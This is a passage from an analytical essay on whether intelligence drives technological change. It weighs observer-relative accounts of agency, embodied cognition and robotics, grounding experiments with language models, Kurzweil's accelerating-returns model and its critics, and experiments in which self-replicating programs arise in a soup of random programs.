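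For Samengo, attribution depends on the system as well as the observer. A system can keep reaching its goal only if it takes in order from outside and gets rid of disorder, as an animal does when it takes in glucose and gives off heat. Not every boundary an observer could draw encloses such a system. An attribution can also fail to predict what the system does. If the demon works only on weekdays, an observer who says that the gas wants to be on the left will make wrong predictions at weekends.

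### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two ways to describe a system. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what serves it. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

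P(agent, given the behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over its possible goals, and D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over possible devices.

A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as having a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much simpler to describe as wanting to win, which takes only a few words, than as a device, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

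Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move, or as an agent heading for one of the balloons. The table gives the "surprise" of each path under each description, calculated as minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability. Lower surprise means a better fit.

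| Path of the triangle | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |
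| Changes its target midway, if agents must keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference in surprise is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the path is e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable if the triangle is an agent as if it is a device.

The last two rows show how much can depend on the observer. If the observer assumes that an agent sticks to one goal, the device description is favoured by about 28. If the observer allows an occasional change of goal, the agent description is favoured by about 34 for exactly the same moves. The verdict on the path along the walls also depends on which goals the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but their calculation included only the four balloons as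 goals. Adding a goal about walls might change the result.

The observer's computing power matters as well. An observer with unlimited computing power could consider devices that work out what an agent would do and then do it. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device would then take only a fixed amount longer than describing it as an agent, however long the observer watched. Such an observer would be in much the same position as Dennett's Martians. Attributing goals is most useful to observers who cannot do so much calculation.

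The observer sets the possible goals, devices and starting probabilities, but the answer then depends on what the triangle does. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids, so it is harder to say whether it would give clear answers for complicated systems.

### A vague word, a necessary frame, or nothing to measure

"Intelligence is in the eye of the observer" could mean that the word is vague, that nobody can measure intelligence without a reference frame, or that there is nothing in the system to measure.

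Few dispute that the word "intelligence" is vague, but this does little harm to forecasts. "Tall" is vague too, and we can still predict that a taller ladder will reach a higher window.

The claim that measurement needs a frame is well supported. Abel and colleagues argue for it for agency and goals, as does Samengo, and the triangle that changes its target is a clear example. For intelligence itself, the best evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof about the choice of reference machine.

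*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes a little further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It discusses a measure of how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system is pursuing a given goal. A mouse that heads straight for a piece of cheese in a maze gets a high score, and one that wanders at random gets a low one. But if the maze has no cheese, wandering is as good a strategy as any other, so the mouse's behaviour doesn't show whether it wants cheese. Even if the mouse finds cheese and eats it, its goal could have been that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. With a second mouse, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do.

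Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether one can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a network's goal is not directly encoded in these numbers, because many different settings can serve the same goal. However, the networks had learned different tasks, and anyone could have observed the difference by running them on examples. The experiment therefore shows only that this way of reading goals from the numbers failed, not that the networks had nothing in them to find. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. They do not call measures of goal-directedness misguided, but think they indicate how well a system fits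 the model used to study it.

The claim that there is nothing to measure comes mainly from social science. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is a status that people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, in social situations, rather than a property that can be located in an individual or quantified. They cite a study in which some people who talked to chatbots came away thinking of them as agents and others did not, as well as earlier sociological work that treats intelligence as something an observer ascribes. They therefore consider it nonsensical to say that AI systems have "increasing agency", and warn that such talk could help companies shift the blame for harm from themselves to their products.

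This argument is convincing about accountability, because whether someone has to answer for an action depends on social rules, and inspecting a machine won't settle it. It is less convincing about ability. People disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent, but it may still solve the same number of problems for all of them. A forecast about invention needs facts about ability. Timaite and Castelle give good reasons not to call this ability "agency", but no reason to think it doesn't exist.

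### The argument that intelligence causes nothing

If observers supply intelligence, one might conclude that it cannot drive technological change at all. The argument would go as follows.

1. Observers ascribe intelligence relative to a reference frame.
2. What observers ascribe in this way is not in the system.
3. Only what is in the system can cause what the system does.
4. Therefore, intelligence causes nothing that the system does, including its inventions.

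Abel and colleagues discuss agency, not intelligence, so they do not establish the opening premise. But anyone who applies a definition like Legg and Hutter's has to decide where the agent ends and what its goals are, so a judgment of intelligence depends on the same choices as a judgment of agency. This makes the premise reasonable for the kind of intelligence that forecasters usually mean.

The argument wrongly infers "not in the system" from "relative to a frame". Velocity is also relative to a frame, yet collisions do damage. If a 1,000-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres per second hits an identical parked car and they lock together, they move off at 10 metres per second. Someone standing by the road calculates that the moving car had 200 kilojoules of kinetic energy and the wreck has 100, so 100 kilojoules went into crushing metal and making heat. Someone driving alongside at a steady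 10 metres per second sees the cars approach each other at 10 metres per second, with 50 kilojoules each, and end up at rest, so she also calculates that 100 kilojoules went into the damage. The observers disagree about each car's speed, but agree on how fast the gap between the cars was closing and how badly the crash bent them.

This refutes the general step, but it does not show that intelligence is like velocity. Physicists have exact rules for converting a measurement from one frame to another, and they can say what stays the same. Without a mathematical definition of reference frames for agents, nobody can do this for intelligence. Some things that observers attribute also have no causal effect. For example, people on Earth see a hunter in the stars of Orion, but that figure does not affect how any star moves.

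Goals, unlike constellations, help us predict behaviour. If we know that the triangle is heading for the magenta balloon, we can tell which way it will probably go if a new wall blocks its path. Dennett considers this kind of pattern real. But only an intervention, not prediction alone, could show that intelligence is a cause.

The two alloy laboratories show that an intervention is possible once the frame is fixed. Suppose an observer treats the staff as the system, takes finding usable alloys as their goal, and measures their ability by how few trials they need. Moving the abler staff into the ordinary laboratory raises its output from two alloys a year to five. A second observer who treats the staff and the test rig as one system will describe the change differently but count the same five alloys. The argument for idleness therefore holds for changes of frame, such as scoring the same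 staff by a more lenient standard, but not for changes in the system.

The premise that only what is inside a system can cause what it does is also too narrow. A key opens a door because its shape matches the lock, and examining the key alone would not reveal this match. If Brooks is right that a robot's intelligence comes partly from how it interacts with the world, the causes of its success lie partly outside the robot. Even a mistaken attribution of intelligence can have effects, though Good had a different kind of cause in mind. Investors may fund a laboratory because they believe its machines are intelligent, and the money may then pay for equipment that leads to inventions.

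Fixing the frame leaves open some questions about what raising intelligence would do. The staff of the ordinary laboratory could cut their trials per alloy from 50 to 20 by developing better judgment, or by memorising published results for the metals they are working on. An observer who counted trials would score them the same either way. If the laboratory then moved to a new family of metals, staff with better judgment might still need only 20 trials, while those who had memorised results might need 50 again.

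## Intelligence as embodied interaction with the world

On the embodied view, part of an engineer's skill with alloys lies outside her head, in bending a sample, watching where it cracks and adjusting the next attempt. If so, a forecaster who imagines raising intelligence while everything else stays fixed may be imagining something impossible. Whether this follows depends on the exact claim about bodies, and people often fail to distinguish four such claims.

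### Four claims about bodies

The most modest claim is that bodies shape intelligence. *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* argues that organs such as the retina, the cochlea and the skin filter raw input into patterns, and that a flexible brain acquires its knowledge by adapting to these patterns. It draws on studies of newborn animals raised in controlled surroundings and on AI models that learn from first-person experience. It concludes that the ability to perceive objects, which many people consider innate, develops this way. A forecaster can accept all this and still compare levels of intelligence, just as we can compare two pupils whose intelligence was shaped by the same school.

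A stronger claim is that cognition (perceiving, remembering, reasoning and so on) needs a body, so that a program without one cannot be intelligent. But even if every intelligent system needs a body, it might be possible to make the system more intelligent without changing its body, just as engineers can improve an engine without changing the fuel it needs.

Some philosophers claim that cognition includes the body. When a child counts on her fingers, they would say that moving the fingers is part of the counting, not just an aid to it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998) and argued that cognition can extend into tools. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so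 Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind. They also cite measurements showing that players of the video game Tetris can turn a falling block on the screen in about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, but need about a second to turn it in their heads. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it.

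If Clark and Chalmers are right, the test rig in an alloy laboratory may be part of the staff's intelligence, and buying a second rig would make the staff more intelligent. But as with Drexler's pool of models, this only changes what the word "intelligence" covers, and a forecaster still has to consider the people and the rigs separately. Where a mind ends therefore matters less for forecasts than how much the work depends on contact with the world.

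### Robots that use the world as their model

Brooks came to the embodied view through robots that worked badly. The best known was Shakey, which researchers at the institute SRI built in the late 1960s. Shakey sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route through the model and carried out the plan. Shakey and two similar robots were extremely slow, even though they could use the most powerful computers available to their builders, who had also partly prepared the surroundings, where almost nothing moved. Much of the computing time went on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning.

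These robots also coped badly with change. In some experiments, someone secretly moved one of Shakey's blocks, usually only once in many hours. Shakey did not perceive the move, but might notice the change later if it affected its current task. Another robot, the Stanford CART, failed because shadows moved with the sun and confused its estimate of its own position.

In the mid-1980s, Brooks began building robots that worked differently. An early one had three layers of control, which all ran continuously and connected sensors to motors without a shared map. The lowest layer moved the robot away from anything close to it. The next made it wander by periodically choosing a new direction. The top layer picked out distant places and headed for them. A higher layer could override a lower one, but if a higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles. If someone moved a chair, the robot had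 no map to correct, and its next sonar reading would register the chair in its new place.

Brooks describes his robots as *situated*, because they respond to the here and now rather than to an abstract description, and *embodied*, because they experience the world directly and their actions immediately affect what they sense. He argues that their intelligence therefore comes from the situation, the way the sensors transform signals, and the physical coupling between robot and world, as well as from the computer. This complements his remark that intelligence is in the eye of the observer. He considers complete models of the world impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

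Brooks seems to have been right about complete models, but partial ones have turned out to be useful. Much faster computers have made it practical to build maps, and many robot vacuum cleaners now map the rooms they clean, including later ones from iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded. Invention also differs from getting around a room. The designer of a new alloy cannot use the metal as its own model because it does not exist yet, so she needs a stand-in, such as a calculation or a comparison with known metals. Once she tests a sample, however, she is doing what Brooks recommends, because she can observe how the metal itself behaves.

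### An ant and a walking machine

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. Its winding path looks like the result of a complicated plan, but the ant only needs to head roughly for home and go around obstacles. Most of the path's complexity comes from the beach. Simon suggests that the complexity of human behaviour may likewise come mostly from the environment.

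The engineer Tad McGeer showed around 1990 that a machine can walk without a controller. His walkers had no motors, sensors or computer, and walked down a gentle slope on legs that swung like pendulums. Each footfall loses a little energy, which the descent replaces. If a small bump disturbs the walk, the shape and weight of the legs bring it back to normal over the next few steps.

Collins, Ruina, Tedrake and Wisse (2005) added small motors to machines of this kind so that they could walk on level ground. They compared walkers by the energy each one used, divided by its weight times the distance it covered. Their Cornell University walker scored about 0.2, much the same as a person. They estimated 3.2, about 16 times as much, for Honda's Asimo, a robot that closely controls its joint angles throughout each step. A related machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology learned to walk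 in under 20 minutes, partly because the mechanics of its body already produced most of the walking motion.

The comparison is unfair to Asimo, which could turn and climb stairs, while the Cornell walker could do little except walk forward. But it does show that a good body can replace a lot of computation. A forecaster who tracked only computing power would have missed this improvement in walking.

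Neither example shows that invention can do without planning, because a device that behaves well without thinking may still depend on careful thought by its designer. The walker has no planner inside it, but McGeer worked out mathematically how such legs would behave before the machine walked. Evolution did something comparable for the ant.

### A brain in a vat

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen used the embodied view to argue against an intelligence explosion. He was replying to Chalmers, who had suggested that developing advanced AI inside a sealed simulation might be safer. Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence would never develop there.

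1. Intelligence is a process of adapting to one's surroundings, not a thing that a brain or program contains.
2. This process needs high-bandwidth contact with the world, which means that a lot of information passes in both directions as the system acts, senses the effects and corrects itself.
3. An AI confined to a computer lacks this contact.
4. Therefore, a confined AI cannot become superhumanly intelligent or start an intelligence explosion.

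He expects superhuman intelligence to come instead from a network of people and machines, which he calls the "Global Brain".

The premise that intelligence is a process of adaptation does not distinguish between acquiring an ability and using it. Stephen Hawking did physics for decades when he could hardly move and could communicate at most fifteen words a minute. Heylighen could answer that Hawking had spent his early life in full contact with the world, and that other people kept supplying him with observations. This is a fair answer, but it supports a narrower premise that a system needs rich contact with the world to become intelligent and more contact to learn new facts about it. It leaves open whether an AI could get the early contact second-hand, from records that people have made.

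The bandwidth needed also depends on the subject. A mathematician can check a proof with pencil and paper, but a metallurgist has to age a sample of an unfamiliar alloy to find out how it ages.

Chalmers replies in *The Singularity: A Reply* that if embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". Developers could put the AI in a robot's body among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. He gives much the same answer to Heylighen's suggestion that a lack of values would slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, which Chalmers says an AI could have.

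This reply defeats the conclusion that an explosion is impossible, because an AI with a body is not in a vat. But Chalmers concedes that simulating the surroundings may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. When he estimates how long it will take to emulate a human brain, he adds "another century for embodiment and environmental interactions". He calls these figures seat-of-the-pants estimates. His own argument can accommodate them because he claims only that greater-than-human AI will arrive within centuries, but forecasts of a century's progress in a few years cannot accommodate such rough figures or such a long delay.

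Heylighen's argument therefore holds only as a point about cost and pace. Suppose a metal part must withstand ten million bends on a rig that bends it 50 times a second. The test takes about 56 hours, however fast the designer thinks. A simulation might be quicker, and it can reveal unnoticed consequences of known laws. But if its equations describe incorrectly how this metal cracks, an AI that learns only from the simulation will be wrong too.

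Recent work on robots gives an idea of how much data and time it takes to train an AI system to act through a body. Developers now often start with a model trained on images and text and train it further to control a robot. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026) calls existing methods of this kind "inherently data-hungry". According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one such model, π0, learned from a shared dataset and about 10,000 hours of its developers' own data from seven robot configurations. One robot working day and night would need almost 14 months to record 10,000 hours, but a hundred robots would need just over four days, so developers who can afford more robots can collect the data much faster.

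The need for robot data may also be falling. The survey lists a smaller model, TinyVLA, that had no general training on robot data and learned from about 50 demonstrations per task. *Action Intent as a Bridge* tries to ease the shortage of robot data by transferring knowledge from videos of people. These methods make bodily experience easier to acquire, but people still have to perform the movements on camera. As long as an AI's knowledge of the physical world comes from robots, rigs and recordings, the growth of its intelligence depends partly on them, which counts against its meeting the own-growth condition for an independent driver.

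### Whether algorithms can act

Chalmers assumes that a program in a robot's body would be embodied in the sense that matters. Jaeger (2023) disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that algorithms do not act in the world as living things do, even when they control a robot.

His argument starts from the fact that organisms make themselves. The enzymes in a cell help to produce the cell's parts, including more enzymes. An organism has to keep doing this to go on existing, so staying alive is a goal that nobody gave it. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, even one as general as completing phrases in some language.

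Jaeger then argues that a robot's body would not help, because computer engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware so that the same machine can run any program. Organisms have no such separation. A cell needs enzymes to read its DNA, the DNA contains the code for those enzymes, and the enzymes work only after they fold into shape in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Organisms also live in what he calls a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and the problem itself may be unclear. An algorithm's world is "small" because it consists entirely of well-defined instructions and data.

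Much of this could be true without affecting forecasts about invention. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. If someone gives a program the goal of finding a usable alloy and it finds one, the program has contributed to technological change, whether or not it has goals of its own.

The point about the large world is more relevant. In 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that mould had killed the bacteria in one of his dishes, and he saw that this was worth investigating even though nobody had set him the problem. If only organisms can recognise such problems, research will still need people however capable programs become. But Jaeger's conclusion that only organisms can do this follows largely from his definitions. He counts the data an algorithm receives as part of its small world because someone must choose the format of the data beforehand. Human eyes also have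 a fixed format, since they respond to only a narrow range of wavelengths, but people still discovered radio waves.

Landgrebe and Smith (2021) go further in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, arguing that nobody can build an intelligent machine with existing mathematics. They consider Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence too weak to describe even an insect, because it leaves out active perception, such as a predator watching its prey and following it through changing surroundings. They prefer Brooks's definition of an intelligent machine as one that can move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

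Landgrebe and Smith distinguish "logic systems", such as engines and computer programs, from "complex systems", such as the weather, animals and conversations. A fixed list of variables can describe a logic system, a long record of its behaviour is a good guide to its future, and it works in much the same way in different surroundings. None of this holds for a complex system. Patterns emerge among children in a playground, for example, but can change at any moment for any number of reasons. Engineers who want to build an intelligent machine need a mathematical model of how it will interact with such surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no adequate model is possible, because new variables keep appearing and past data are never representative.

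The argument shows that no model of a complex system will be exact for long, but not that a machine needs an exact model. Weather forecasts are useful for several days, although they fail over longer periods. Brooks, whose definition Landgrebe and Smith adopt, held that a robot can act competently without a complete model of its surroundings.

Their argument also led them to a prediction that now looks wrong. They claimed that machines cannot learn to hold real conversations from recorded ones, and that any machine trained this way would soon fail to meet basic human expectations. They pointed out that chatbots still could not smoothly book a room or a flight. Two years later Jaeger, who shares their pessimism about machine intelligence, described language models whose conversation had impressed even experts. Landgrebe and Smith could insist that these are not real conversations, but a machine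 whose conversation is merely good enough can still be useful in research.

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, dispute the usual idea of embodiment, arguing that there is nothing special about moving through physical space. An image classifier, a language model and a walking robot all turn inputs into outputs, and people decide in advance what counts as an input for each. A robot can choose what to look at next, which may help it learn causes and effects faster, but a program without a body could learn the same things from a large enough set of observations.

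Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that a system is embodied only if it takes part in making, maintaining and changing its own body, and has something to lose if it fails. A phone can warn its owner that the battery is low, but running out does the phone no harm, since it works just as well once recharged. Most robots are like the phone in this respect. Beaulieu and Kriegman therefore conclude that a program that cannot move at all might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. They don't claim that any existing language model meets these conditions.

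They suggest that machines of this kind might solve problems for which nobody knows what to observe or what to try. Their best example comes from the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who grew metal threads in a solution by passing current through it. He supplied energy for growth only where the threads showed signs of responding to sound, and they developed a sensitivity to vibration that he had not designed. Pask still chose the problem, but the threads developed their own way of detecting sound, which an ordinary computer could not have done with its existing hardware.

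### What language models learn without a body

In a 1948 report, Turing doubted that machines could learn languages, because he thought learning them would depend too much on "sense organs and locomotion". Brooks recounts that Turing therefore recommended games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Language models have since learned languages mainly from text. This shows that a system can use language competently without a body of its own, though its concepts may still lack something that bodies supply.

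Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,400 English words. "Grounding" is the connection between a concept and experience of the thing it refers to. In earlier studies, thousands of people had each rated some of the words, and together their ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven of these do not refer directly to the senses or to movement, such as how pleasant or exciting the word is. Six concern the senses, such as how far people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern movements of parts of the body. Xu and colleagues gave four language models nearly the same instructions. (When they asked how far the models experienced things, the models replied that they had no body, so they asked how far human beings do.)

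They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Main training data | Not sensory or motor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
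| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on movement, as the embodied view predicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe movements in words, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, especially on dimensions closely related to vision in human ratings. The strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across dimensions, and for about 26% in a comparison of Gemini with PaLM. This suggests that training on images helped. But GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and outsiders cannot inspect how companies trained these models.

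GPT-4's ratings for touch also matched individual people's ratings more closely than people's ratings matched one another, although the model had never touched anything. This is partly because individual ratings are noisy, so a model that gives typical answers will tend to match each person fairly well. Still, the result shows that people have written down a lot of what they know through touch. Learning this from text takes far more language than any person hears or reads. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a model such as GPT-3 is trained on as much text as someone could read in 20,000 years. Learning through a body may therefore be much more efficient, even where it is not the only way to learn about the world.

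Later research narrowed the gap without giving the model a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of the same kind. They measured how well the model's pattern of similarities between words matched the human pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. For English words, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58, so the model had not just memorised answers for particular words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the match for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

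Training on questions and answers about the senses, however, did little to improve the model's ratings. Wu and colleagues conclude that the improvement depends heavily on the form of the task. It would be odd for a metallurgist to be able to estimate hardness on a form but not answer questions about it. The ratings that closed the gap also came from people, so the model was still learning from bodily experience second-hand.

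Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar dependence on the task in 21 newer models. In one experiment they gave each model 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked what came to mind. They sorted the answers into four kinds and compared how often people and models gave each kind for each word. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models relied too much on associations between words and mentioned emotions and inner states too seldom, and larger models were not reliably better. When the models rated words on named dimensions instead, the best reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did improve. The models can evidently report much of what people associate with a word when asked about it directly, but they don't mention it in the same way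 when the question is open-ended.

These experiments measure how closely models resemble people, not how capable they are. A model could associate "justice" with other words where people think of feelings, and still design a good alloy. For invention, a more informative test would be whether a model that can describe bending a metal bar as people do can also predict when the bar will break.

*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) argues that if meaning depends on the type of experience, models trained on text, on captioned images and on physical interaction should represent concepts in incompatible ways. It cites a 2023 result that counts against this for text and images, in which a simple linear formula could convert a text-only model's representations into those of a model trained on images and text.

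Connecting language to action may take more work. According to *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), developers of robot models mostly represent actions as movements in physical space, and leave the models to learn in training how these movements relate to words. Handing someone a cup and throwing it at them can begin with almost the same arm movement, while opening a door, a jar and an umbrella takes different movements, though people use the same word for all three. A robot could therefore collect thousands of hours of experience without its model linking that experience to what it had already learned from text.

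## Computation as a cause of change

Brains, robots and language models all process information, and some writers consider this computation a more basic cause of technological change than intelligence. On their view, intelligence speeds up invention because it is a kind of computation, so forecasters should look at computation first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases this view on historical trends, and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas bases it on the nature of life and intelligence.

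### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes technology as a continuation of biological evolution and claims that both speed up because each stage builds on the results of the last. People use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on it, so the rate of exponential growth rises. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects a new one to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

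His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil explains the trend with a small model, which comes down to two equations:

V = c₁ × W

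yearly increase in W = c₂ × N × V

Here V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending on computation, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Together, the equations imply that V grows at a proportional rate of c₁ × c₂ × N. If spending stays constant, computing power per dollar doubles at regular intervals. If spending triples, it doubles three times as often. The acceleration therefore comes entirely from N. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially, but the model doesn't explain why.

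By this formula, cutting the doubling time from three years to one should have taken only three times the spending. Spending on computers grew far more than that between the 1940s and 2001, so each dollar must have contributed less and less to the rate of improvement. The model also doesn't treat engineers, factories or materials as separate factors, because knowledge in it grows only through computation. Computation comes close to meeting the own-growth condition for an independent driver in this model, since it needs only steady spending, but that result follows from how Kurzweil set up the equations.

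Kurzweil calls computing hardware necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, and expects people to develop the software partly by copying the design of the brain.

### Counting milestones

The plot of 49 machines shows that computation became cheaper, not that technology as a whole sped up. For the broader claim, Kurzweil relies on a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which major steps in biological and technological evolution come closer and closer together toward the present. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he considers the exponential trend in technology proof that a "Singularity" is inevitable, and he expects it by 2045. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already questioned such trends in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asking whether they merely link arbitrarily chosen milestones.

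The physicist Theodore Modis is well placed to judge the data because he collected it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he took 302 events from about 15 timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones. One timeline consisted of his own guesses, and another source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

In his own analysis, Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings, multiplied by the time until the next one. The change credited to a milestone therefore depends only on the gap before the next one. He dates DNA and the transistor to 1950 and the next milestone, the Internet, to 1995, a gap of 45 years. If he had included the Moon landing of 1969, the gap would have shrunk to 19 years, and the change credited to DNA and the transistor would have more than doubled.

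Modis also suggests the crowding may be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Suppose people in any age remember one great event from 50 years ago, one from 100, one from 200 and one from 400. Their chart would show progress accelerating towards the day they drew it, whether in 1500 or 2000.

The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart and concluded that the Singularity should already be imminent, not 40 years away. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil calls this extension "utterly invalid" because both axes of the chart are logarithmic. He is right, since a logarithmic scale of years before the present can never go past the present. For the same reason, no one can use the chart to predict when the Singularity will come.

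When Modis fitted an exponential curve to the milestones, it predicted new ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change within a year of 2022. He prefers an S-curve, which levels off and puts the next milestone in 2033. His S-curves have failed too. He thought Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. Neither kind of curve is reliable unless one knows what is driving the growth.

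### Programs that copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas explains change through computation. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), that brains are computers "very literally". In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he extends this to life as a whole. He builds on the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out around 1950 how a machine could reproduce. It would need a description of itself that it could both follow and copy, as a cell does with its DNA. Following coded instructions is computation, so Agüera y Arcas concludes that self-reproduction, and therefore life, is computational. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt, *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (2025), he adds that evolution selects for intelligence in the same way as for life, because organisms that copy themselves in a changing environment benefit from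 predicting it. In the foreword to *What Is Intelligence?*, Benjamin Bratton suggests that life and technology may be a single "factory" with computation at its centre.

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters each. Ten of the 256 possible characters are instructions in a minimal programming language called BFF, such as "copy this character" or "add one". In each round, the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program and separated the two halves again. Programs and data share the same string, so programs can overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers gave the programs no goal and did not score them.

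In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The table compares these runs with three controls.

| Version of the experiment | Rounds | Runs with a take-over |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | 40% |
| Standard, but short | 128 | 0.3% |
| Short, with one hand-written replicator added | 128 | 22% |
| No random mutation, fixed series of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

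The short runs suggest that the random starting strings seldom included a replicator, though these runs would have missed most replicators, since even the hand-written one took over only 22% of the time. The last control shows that take-overs do not depend on mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

They had no such success with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can express any computation. No replicators appeared after billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over when the researchers added them. The shortest they managed to write was 60 characters long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect this is too long to arise easily by chance. According to the publisher's description of *What Is Life?* (Penguin Random House), the first part of the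 larger book, life evolves spontaneously in environments that can support computation. The SUBLEQ result suggests that this claim is too strong, and that the environment must also make copying easy.

The first experiment could detect replicators only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same group, followed up in *BFF* by testing individual programs. They ran each program next to random characters over several generations and checked whether most of it survived. This let them compare the soup with drawing strings at random.

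| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average, per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all characters equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, half of the characters instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful character added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Replicators appeared in the soup about six times faster than with blind sampling, but 53 times slower than with sampling from the best mix of characters. The second comparison favours sampling somewhat, because the researchers chose that mix knowing what helps a program to copy itself. Knierim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. Interaction is still necessary for a take-over, because a replicator must run in order to spread.

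In the experiment, computation therefore has a limited causal role. A replicator may be present by chance, but it remains a single string unless we run the strings as programs, which allows it to copy itself and fill the soup. Natural selection explains why replicators become common, because they replace programs that don't copy themselves, but selection depends on something doing the copying. Running the programs does this in the soup, while chemistry does it in a cell, and the experiment cannot show whether that chemistry is also computation.

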